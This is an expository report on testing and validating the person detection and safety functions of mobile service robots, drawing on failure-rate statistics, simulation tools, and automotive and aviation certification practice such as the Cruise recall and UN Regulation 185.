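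Testers can often stop earlier by using a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial and ends when it is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one that needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number. It finished sooner when the researchers graded how far the robot got with its task instead of recording only success or failure. For a person detector, the grade could be the distance at which it first detects somebody. Without such a method, a tester who keeps checking and stops as soon as one version looks better will too often pick a winner by chance.

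Comparing two simulators is harder still. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which reviews tests of robot hands, estimates that it takes several hundred paired real and simulated trials to show that one simulator's results correlate more strongly with real results than another's.

### Three million hours without a failure

Safety functions have to meet much lower failure rates, such as performance level d's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. If such failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of *T* hours without one is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million hours, a tester needs

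*T* = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

without a single dangerous failure. One robot would have to run day and night for about 340 years. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need a little over a year, and none of them could receive a new version of the network in that time. If a single dangerous failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

Simulation can run faster than real time, but the simulated hours are useful only to the extent that the simulator produces realistic hazards at realistic rates. Most of those hours would also be uneventful, and a million hours of cleaning an empty corridor would hardly test a robot's person detection.

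### Staging the rare situations

Testers can instead skip the uneventful hours and create the dangerous moments on purpose. They divide the risk into situations and estimate two numbers for each: how often it occurs per hour on site, *f*ᵢ, and how likely the robot is to fail when it does, *p*ᵢ. The overall rate of failures is

*λ* = Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

The laboratory supplies *p*ᵢ and the real site supplies *f*ᵢ. The frequencies below are invented to show the calculation. In each situation, the robot has completed 300 staged runs without a failure.

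| Situation | Frequency on site | Upper bound on failures per encounter | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps out from behind a pillar | Once in 10 hours | 1% | Once in 1,000 hours |
| A child squats in the robot's path | Once in 200 hours | 1% | Once in 20,000 hours |
| A person lies on the floor | Once in 10,000 hours | 1% | Once in 1 million hours |

Together, the three situations cause at most about one failure in 950 hours. The bound for each situation holds with 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. At two minutes per run, the 900 runs would take 30 hours. The robot would have to work on site for three million hours to meet 300 people lying on the floor.

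The pillar accounts for 95% of the total in the table, so another 3,000 clean runs with the pillar would lower the bound far more than any number of runs with a person on the floor, although that case may be more alarming.

Even so, one failure in 950 hours is a thousand times too many for a safety function at level d. Staged tests alone can hardly show that the camera meets this limit, because the pillar test would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. The usual solution is to add an independent safety function, such as a certified laser scanner or a bumper. If the scanner fails to stop the robot in at most one of 1,000 cases where the camera has missed somebody, the combined rate drops to about one failure in a million hours.

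Multiplying the two systems' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. Dark clothing in a dim corridor may be hard to detect with a camera, and it also reflects little of a scanner's light. A person lying on the floor may have an unusual shape that is hard for the network to recognize, and may also lie below the scanner's beam. Testers therefore need to include situations that are difficult for both systems and measure how often they fail together.

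A separate safety layer can also hide how poor the rest of the software is. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, 2025) tested two experimental navigation programs for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. The robot's collision protection stopped it in 42.2% of the simulated runs with one program and in 7.7% with the other. Most of this difference would not have shown up in a count of collisions alone. Frequent stops also mean that safety depends more heavily on the collision protection.

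### Tools that choose the situations

Engineers no longer have to list every test situation by hand, because recent tools vary scenes systematically, search for failures, or use a language model to invent encounters.

Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, present a systematic testing tool. A developer specifies what may vary, and the tool generates the combinations and runs them in parallel. For a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, the researchers varied the map, route, obstacles, sensor noise and some software settings, which gave 5,480 configurations on five maps. They ran each one 20 times, producing more than 100,000 runs and 1,873 simulated kilometres in about seven hours on a computing cluster.

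A failure rate measured over twenty runs is uncertain by up to 22 percentage points either way. This is too coarse for a safety case but good enough to separate configurations that nearly always fail from those that nearly always succeed. In the safety tests, 94% of the failed runs belonged to configurations in which every run failed, mainly scenes with many obstacles or with a box that suddenly appeared on the route. Failures in all the tests clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls. An engineer can reproduce a failure that happens every time, so these are useful scenes to build in a laboratory.

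Pasch and colleagues simulated a laser scanner with noise and lost readings, but their tests did not include learned perception or people, and they have not yet compared the results with a real robot. They excluded runs that failed at start-up from the rates. The safety analysis covers 25,966 runs, fewer than the 37,440 expected from 1,872 safety configurations with 20 runs each.

Khatiri and colleagues used a search tool that starts with a simple scene, such as two boxes with a gap between them, and moves, turns or resizes the obstacles so that the robot passes ever closer to them. The tool generated 429 tests for the first navigation program, which completed 40.3% of them. The second program completed 71.2% of the same tests. The researchers then generated 422 new tests aimed at the second program, and its success rate dropped to 68.3%. Success rates on such tests therefore depend on which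 program the search was designed to defeat. Using the same tests for both programs makes the comparison fairer, although tests built against one program may still put it at a disadvantage.

ANYbotics then used the tool for six months. During field tests, its engineers found two new types of failure and asked for simulated tests that targeted them. In a survey of eight engineers, most considered the tool valuable for deciding what to test on the real robot, and all rated it effective at finding unknown failures. One engineer still recommended retesting in the real world.

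In *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), Wu, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that processes both images and text, to generate human behaviour. They gave it a labelled map of a virtual warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from people. The model described a plausible scene, assigned tasks to two simulated workers and chose their paths. After each run, it received the results and adjusted the paths to make the robot more likely to violate the requirement. The robot was a PAL Robotics transport platform with two laser scanners.

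The researchers compared this with a version of the method that received no feedback. The table shows the average number of collisions between the robot and a person when the robot was required to keep a safe distance.

| Route | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback produced more collisions on every route, though hardly more on the fourth. It also made the simulated movements of people and robot less varied on all five routes. Wu and colleagues report that the guided search covered fewer of the rare but potentially critical cases that unguided generation sometimes found. They suggest combining the two methods. A tester could use the guided search to examine a known weakness in detail and spend part of the time on scenes generated without guidance.

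### Why the weights have to come from the field

A tool that looks for failures will find many, and the share of failed runs then depends on how hard it looked. The safety tests by Pasch and colleagues show how large this effect can be. About 36% of the runs they analysed belonged to configurations that always failed, and the overall failure rate was 39%. In the remaining runs, the robot failed only 3.6% of the time. If the always-failing scenes made up 1% of what the robot met in a real building, and everything else stayed the same, the overall rate would be

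0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 3.6% ≈ 4.6%.

Both calculations use the same robot and software and differ only in the mix of scenes. The simulation cannot show which mix is right.

The proportion of upright and kneeling people can also determine which detector is better. Suppose detector A misses 2% of upright people and 10% of kneeling ones, while detector B misses 1% and 30%. B misses fewer people overall if less than about 5% of them are kneeling, and A misses fewer if the share is higher.

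| Share of people who are kneeling | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, for example in a station | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 20%, for example in a nursery | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| 50%, in a test set full of difficult cases | 6.0% | 15.5% |

Detector B is better in the station and detector A is better in the nursery. The ranking reverses when about 5% of people are kneeling. A laboratory can measure the four miss rates precisely and still recommend the wrong detector if it guesses the share of kneeling people.

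Researchers have used this kind of reweighting for self-driving cars. In importance sampling, they simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this when they calculate the overall rate. Badithela and colleagues note that the real mix of situations is difficult to model, and that errors in that model can bias the resulting guarantee.

Field data for the weights are easier to collect than field data on failures, because they don't require a robot that can safely drive on its own. A manufacturer can push a robot with recording sensors through the building, or set up a camera where privacy rules allow it, and have people count the encounters. The count must not rely on the detector under test, which would undercount the people it tends to miss, such as those who are kneeling. The recordings should include busy hours and different seasons, and some should show a robot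 at work, because people walk differently when one is in their way.

Field recordings can also reveal situations that are missing from the list. If observers review 1,000 hours and find no relevant encounter outside the list, the 95% upper bound on such encounters is about three per 1,000 hours. In the example with the pillar, the child and the person on the floor, the upper bound for all listed situations together was about one failure per 1,000 hours. If the robot failed in half of the unlisted encounters, they could cause up to 1.5 failures per 1,000 hours, which is more than the bound for the three listed situations combined. More hours of observation would then reduce the uncertainty more than additional laboratory runs.

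## How laboratory and field testing are combined for cars and aircraft

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers dealt with rare failures long before service robots worked among the public. Both industries gather evidence from rigs, closed sites and ordinary use, and their regulators have views on how far to trust simulated results. Like service robots, cars encounter untrained people at close range. Aircraft must meet stricter failure limits and have a longer history of using simulation in certification.

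### From component rig to public road

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a self-driving car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Developers therefore collect most of their evidence before the car goes on the road.

Engineers can test a car's braking for pedestrians in four settings. On a component rig, they connect the real vision computer, sometimes with its camera, to simulated traffic to check whether the computer keeps up and what happens if the camera is unplugged mid-scene. On a vehicle-in-the-loop bench, the complete car brakes against rollers or motors while its sensors receive a simulated pedestrian. On a closed track, the car brakes on asphalt in front of a dummy. On public roads, it meets real pedestrians, at first with a trained driver ready to take over.

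Testers can use the same scenario at several stages. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) described an early concept for approving self-driving cars in which a shared database supplies scenarios for both simulation and track tests. Most scenarios would run only in simulation. For those that run in both, comparing the results would show how far the simulation can be trusted.

### A shuttle bus and a cyclist in Berlin

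Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, tested a real automated shuttle bus on a test bench at the Technical University of Berlin. The bus follows a cyclist. Its front camera delivers 20 images a second, and software estimates the positions of people's joints. Raising a hand above the head starts and stops the following function.

On the bench, the bus stays in place. Electric motors resist the turning of the wheels as the road would, an actuator pushes back against the steering, and a screen shows the virtual road to the camera. A person rides a stationary bicycle in the same virtual world and sees the bus on another screen. Sensors on the bicycle and trackers on the rider's wrists control the virtual cyclist shown to the bus.

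In this arrangement the rider can safely hesitate, or swerve when the bus comes too close, unlike simulated pedestrians that follow fixed paths. But the camera films a computer-generated figure, so the bench cannot show whether a detector would fail on a real rain cape.

The researchers ran three manoeuvres twice each on the bench and on a proving ground, 12 runs in all, with the cyclist riding at about 4.5 km/h. The bus took similar paths in both places when the cyclist's speeds were similar. They based this on plots of the paths and gave no figure for the remaining difference. A configuration error also shortened the straight route on the bench. Two runs per condition are enough to show that the bench works, but too few to measure its reality gap.

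The proving-ground data also had a weakness, because the researchers calculated the cyclist's position from the bus's own camera, lidar and satellite receiver, with the help of a trained detector. Positions obtained this way are acceptable for comparing paths, but using them to score detection would be circular.

They also measured how long the rider's actions took to reach the picture in front of the camera.

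| Rider's action | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Raising an arm | 89 ms |
| Lowering an arm | 188 ms |
| Steering | 225 ms |
| Front brake | 198 ms |
| Pedalling harder while moving | 1,345 ms |

In 225 ms, a cyclist riding at 4.5 km/h travels 28 cm, which hardly matters to a bus following at a distance. At 15 km/h the cyclist travels 94 cm, enough to determine whether a bus brakes in time for someone who cuts in front of it. The bench therefore suits slow interactions better than emergencies, which are the main reason for keeping a real cyclist out of the bus's path.

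### MMRHP and its measurements

Full-size benches are expensive. *MMRHP* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller platform, in which a 1:28-scale car drives through a model town 4.2 metres square. The title stands for "miniature mixed-reality hardware-in-the-loop platform", but the test is vehicle-in-the-loop, because the driving software receives only simulated sensor data. That software was Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system.

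Before testing Autoware, the researchers measured the platform's tracking error. They tracked the car with a consumer virtual-reality tracker and corrected the tracker's distortions using laser distance measurements. On 687 test points not used for the correction, the remaining root-mean-square error was 10.27 mm, which at a scale of 1:28 corresponds to about 29 cm on a real road.

The scale also affects Autoware's baseline result, an average deviation of 0.25 m from the intended path. This figure must refer to the full-size virtual town, because the researchers later report a deviation of 19.35 m, which would not fit on the model. If the virtual town is 28 times larger than the model, 0.25 m is about 9 mm on the table, which is no more than the tracker's error. The baseline deviation may therefore be due to tracker error as much as to Autoware.

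The delays came from four parts of the loop.

| Part of the loop | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the car's position | 0.3 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Updating the simulator and its sensors | 36.3 ms | About 23 ms |
| Autoware's calculation | 15.5 ms | 9.0 ms |
| Sending the command to the car | 8.6 ms | 1.2 ms |

The simulator caused most of the variation, which an average alone would have hidden. The researchers then added a fixed delay to the commands. Autoware's deviation stayed at about half a metre with up to 20 ms added, but jumped to 19.35 m with 40 ms, and the car failed to take a turn. A developer who tested only 0 and 20 ms would have concluded that the software tolerated delay well.

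Li and colleagues put the limit at about 49 ms of total delay. That matches the 40 ms of added delay plus the 8.6 ms for sending commands, but excludes the time taken by the simulator and Autoware. The whole loop takes about 61 ms with no added delay and about 101 ms at the point of failure. An engineer comparing a different rig with the 49 ms figure would need to count the same parts.

The limit also depends on this particular car. The car took 0.85 seconds to complete 90% of its response to a steering command, and its speed changed by more than twice the commanded amount. The researchers say rescaling the commands could correct this calibration error. Li and colleagues say the simplified vehicle is the main limitation, and they leave perception problems such as sensor noise to future work. So far, tests on the platform have shown how delay affects control but very little about learned perception.

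In the final test, Autoware drove for 98 seconds through a junction with five virtual vehicles without a collision. The time to collision, calculated as if both vehicles kept their speed and direction, fell as low as 1.06 seconds, a near miss that a pass/fail result would not have shown.

### What the UN rules require of virtual evidence

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety "through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials" (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and their systems must drive at least as well as a competent human.

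One set is a global technical regulation, which each country can decide whether to adopt. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

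Neither text sets a pass mark, as a driving test does. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle regulation catalogue website GlobalAutoRegs, quotes a session report that describes the rules as relying more on company processes, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley points out that the draft global regulation requires the system not to cause a collision but sets no numerical limits.

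The manufacturer has to define its own numbers instead. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells software for this purpose, quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to explain how it chose its scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and technical failures, and which measures and targets it used to judge whether they cover the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road results together provide enough coverage. Many test kilometres therefore do not help if they were all driven in dry weather.

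Elliot London of the simulator company rFpro writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document the assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty of their simulation tools, estimate the numerical error, and explain any differences from real results. The draft does not set a required level of realism, but the simulation's quality has to be proportionate to the risk. A late proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to state the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

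Combined coverage leaves a loophole unless assessors apply these requirements to each condition separately. A manufacturer with hardly any track or road data in low sun could fill the gap with 10,000 simulated runs. The coverage table would look complete, even though nobody had compared the simulation with reality in low sun, the condition for which the manufacturer relies on it most. Tests with small cars have shown that simulation can mislead when the light changes in this way. A useful table would list the number of simulated runs and the number of paired real runs for every condition.

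Assessors can also order tests of their own. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the industry body SAE proposed in April that these tests should check the accuracy of the manufacturer's results, except for road tests, which nobody can repeat exactly, and the European Commission suggested that assessors may use virtual tests within the toolchain's capabilities. The guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) listed it for revision in September.

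ISO is preparing a standard for judging virtual test environments, but it will not cover how to validate individual sensor models. These models matter most for testing learned perception, because a simulator may reproduce traffic and timing correctly and still render pedestrians who are easier to detect than real ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or areas and in car parks. Its definition of operational safety includes the risks from false or missed detections that occur without any technical fault, such as when a detector runs as designed but misses a person. The regulation assesses unreasonable risk relative to a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

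### A fault that appeared on the road

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after certain collisions, and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in its recall report that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. Otherwise the car would have stayed where it was. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras until the final stop. The software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them as part of a person. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after such a collision.

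The company had by then tested in simulation and with safety drivers, and its cars had driven about five million miles with nobody at the wheel. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39% at the higher rate, and 1 − e^(−5/100) ≈ 5% at the lower one.

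It was therefore more likely than not that the cars would have driven this far without revealing the fault, so waiting for it to appear on the road was a poor way to find it. A track test with a dummy lying partly under the bumper would be easy to stage and take minutes. Thinking of this test would have helped Cruise far more than driving more miles.

Testing of driver assistance and automated cars had focused mostly on detection before impact. The Cruise case shows that perception is also needed after contact. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a cleaning robot's bumper touches someone, because the person may have fallen in front of the wheels or behind them.

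The UN rules make this kind of discovery part of the system by requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events, and by requiring each vehicle to record data. Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the true test will come from operational experience. That is realistic, but it means that some of the evidence comes after the public has been exposed to the risk.

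### Ground rigs for aircraft

Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot pull over when a system fails, so manufacturers try to find faults before the first flight. They build a full-size test frame, called an iron bird, with the real hydraulic pumps, electrical supply, flight-control computers and actuators in roughly the positions they will have in the aircraft. A computer simulates the flight.

When a pilot in the attached cockpit moves the controls, the real flight computers send commands to the real actuators, which move against forces that imitate those of the air. Sensors measure the movement, and the simulation calculates how the aircraft would respond and feeds the corresponding speed, altitude and attitude back to the flight computers. This is a hardware-in-the-loop test on the scale of a building. Engineers can cut a hydraulic line or switch off a generator during a simulated landing.

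Ground rigs for aircraft are least realistic in the parts that sense the outside world. They have no airflow, so engineers have to inject the air data, as a robot test bench injects lidar data for a simulated corridor. The result of a fault test then depends on where engineers inject the fault.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that simulator tests can miss a hazard when they reproduce some of a fault's effects but not the fault itself. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended MCAS movements with pilots in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause them. The real failure also triggered speed and altitude warnings and shook the control column, so the crews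 had to work out the cause amid several alarms that the test pilots had not faced.

A robot tester who simulated a camera failure by deleting a person from the detector's output would be making the same mistake. The planner would receive a list that was correct except for one missing entry. A smeared lens would also disturb the robot's position estimate and perhaps fill its map with false obstacles, so the tester should smear the lens.

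After rig testing, crews test the aircraft itself in small steps. They taxi first, then fly at moderate speeds and altitudes, and analyse the data before they approach the limits. Engineers compare each flight with the simulation and correct the model where the two differ. The simulation becomes more reliable as testing continues, and the crew can learn the limits without exceeding them.

### What the aviation regulators ask of machine learning

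European and US rules require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one per billion flight hours. By the calculation used for robot safety functions, showing this through operation alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. The world's airliners together fly some tens of millions of hours a year, so even the whole fleet would need decades.

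Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the reliability of components and the independence of backups. Software has no wear rate to put into the calculation, so regulators instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more serious. For the most critical software, the developer must trace every piece of code to a requirement and show that tests exercise the code thoroughly.

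This does not work for a neural network. Its program is a short sequence of multiplications and additions, and a handful of images can run nearly all of it. The network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement that an inspector could read.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a replacement in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and leaves more independent systems for later. The applicant must define the operational design domain, show that the data cover it and represent it fairly, and keep the test data separate from the training data. Developers must verify the trained network again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because the conversion may change its output. The system must also detect inputs outside the conditions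 it was designed for.

The paper was guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on the same ideas.

In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance that outlines how the agency intends to develop its methods. Its central distinction is between learned AI, which stays fixed after training, and learning AI, which continues to change in use. The agency wants to gain experience with simple, less critical applications before moving to more complex and critical ones. A robot that its manufacturer retrains every week falls between the two categories, because each version is fixed but soon replaced.

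### Landing an airliner with cameras

Airliners have landed automatically for decades, usually by following radio beams from transmitters beside the runway. In its ATTOL project, Airbus tried to replace the beams with forward-facing cameras on the aircraft and image-recognition software developed with machine learning. The software located the runway in the images, and the flight controls kept the aircraft on the centreline.

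On 18 December 2019, an A350-1000 made eight automatic take-offs in about four and a half hours at Toulouse. The pilots set the engine levers and monitored the aircraft while it accelerated, stayed on the centreline and lifted its nose. In June 2020, Airbus reported that it had finished the project after more than 500 flights. About 450 of these collected video for developing the algorithms, and six others tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings per flight.

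Nine in ten flights were therefore for collecting data, while human pilots flew. The network was exposed to real runways, light and vibration long before it was allowed to steer. Developers of service robots can do the same by running the detector, disconnected from the brakes, while they push a robot through a building to count encounters.

The 30 landings are weak evidence of reliability. Even if every one was perfect, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. Airbus announced the number of flights but gave no figures for touchdown accuracy, and the project did not lead directly to a certified system.

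Simulation lets manufacturers test established automatic landing systems much more thoroughly than a few flights alone would. The rules allow an aircraft to touch down within 60 metres of the start of the runway, for example, only about once in a million landings. To check this, the manufacturer simulates a very large number of landings, with varied wind, weight and runway slope, and makes only enough real landings to show that the simulation matches them.

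The statistics behind this are simple. Suppose that the touchdown points average 450 metres from the start of the runway and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. A chance of one in a million lies 4.75 standard deviations from the average, so the requirement becomes

*σ* ≤ (450 − 60) / 4.75 ≈ 82 metres.

Thirty landings are enough to estimate *σ* with a standard error of about 13%. The manufacturer uses this ordinary spread of results to assess an event too rare to observe in testing.

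Extrapolating from a small sample of landings to the rare bad one only works if the bad landing is an extreme version of a normal one, with a little more wind and a slightly later flare. A neural network may fail in a different way. If it mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway once in 10,000 approaches, the chance of this happening in 30 landings is 0.3%. The correct landings would give no sign of the problem, because their touchdown points would still fit a normal distribution.

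The same applies to a person detector. A tester can measure how the distance of first detection varies among walking adults and estimate how often it will be too short. That estimate does not cover a person in a fire-protection suit whom the network fails to recognise as a person. The tester has to search for separate groups of failures like this one, and a smooth curve through the ordinary cases can make the detector seem safer than it is.

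### What carries over to service robots

Roads and runways are much more uniform than the places where robots work. Roads have markings, signs and traffic laws, and runways look alike worldwide because they follow international standards. A cleaning robot may have to work in a carpeted library one day and a wet underpass the next. Car and aircraft makers can also spend far more on each model than robot makers can.

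| | Cars | Aircraft | Mobile service robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Roads with common signs and rules | Standard runways and controlled airspace | Whatever building or park the customer has |
| People nearby | Road users who mostly know the rules | Mainly trained crew and ground staff | Anyone, including small children |
| Response when perception is in doubt | Slow down or stop, which can be dangerous in traffic | Hand over to the pilot or break off the landing | Stop, which is usually safe |
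| Place for staged tests | Test tracks | Ground rigs and test flights | Replica rooms and closed-off parts of the site |

Mobile service robots have a great advantage over cars and aircraft because they are easy to stop. A 300 kg cleaning robot moving at 1 metre per second has a kinetic energy of 150 joules, about a thousandth of the 145,000 joules of a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h. The robot also needs only centimetres to stop on a dry floor. A manufacturer can therefore add a bumper that limits the harm even when perception has failed completely, which is not possible for a fast car or an aircraft.

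Time-to-collision alerts are hard to apply to service robots because the robots come so close to people. A person and a robot half a metre apart, approaching each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, will make contact in 0.19 seconds. Li and colleagues set their alert at 1.5 seconds to collision. At the same closing speed in a corridor, that alert would go off at 3.9 metres and would sound almost constantly. Robot testers need their own limits, based on contact force and clearance as well as time.

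The car industry's comparison with human drivers is also hard to apply to service robots. Authorities have accident statistics for drivers, however imperfect, but nobody keeps comparable figures for how often a person with a floor-cleaning machine bumps into a commuter. A robot manufacturer therefore cannot easily argue that its product is as safe as a competent human. It has to justify a limit directly, for example from the force a child's leg can tolerate.

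Other practices cost little and carry over well:

- Engineers can measure the delay and position error of a rig before they use it to judge a robot, as Li and colleagues did.
- A manufacturer can state, for each condition in the operational design domain, how many simulated runs it has paired with real ones.
- A team can raise a robot's speed and the number of people around it in steps, and compare each step with the prediction, as flight-test crews do.
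- A robot can record the seconds before every emergency stop or contact, and the manufacturer can turn each recording into a test scene.

Software updates remain difficult in all three fields. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that the UN should regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, testing and change control. Manufacturers could then update a model without a new approval each time. This would suit robot makers, who update often, but it works only if the process includes tests sensitive enough to catch an update that makes the model worse. For example, any regression test without a person under the car would have missed the Cruise fault.

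Some service robots may come under vehicle rules. Expert groups working for the UN forum have concluded that delivery robots could need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A delivery robot that uses both pavements and crossings would then need evidence covering both traffic at 50 km/h and toddlers within arm's length.
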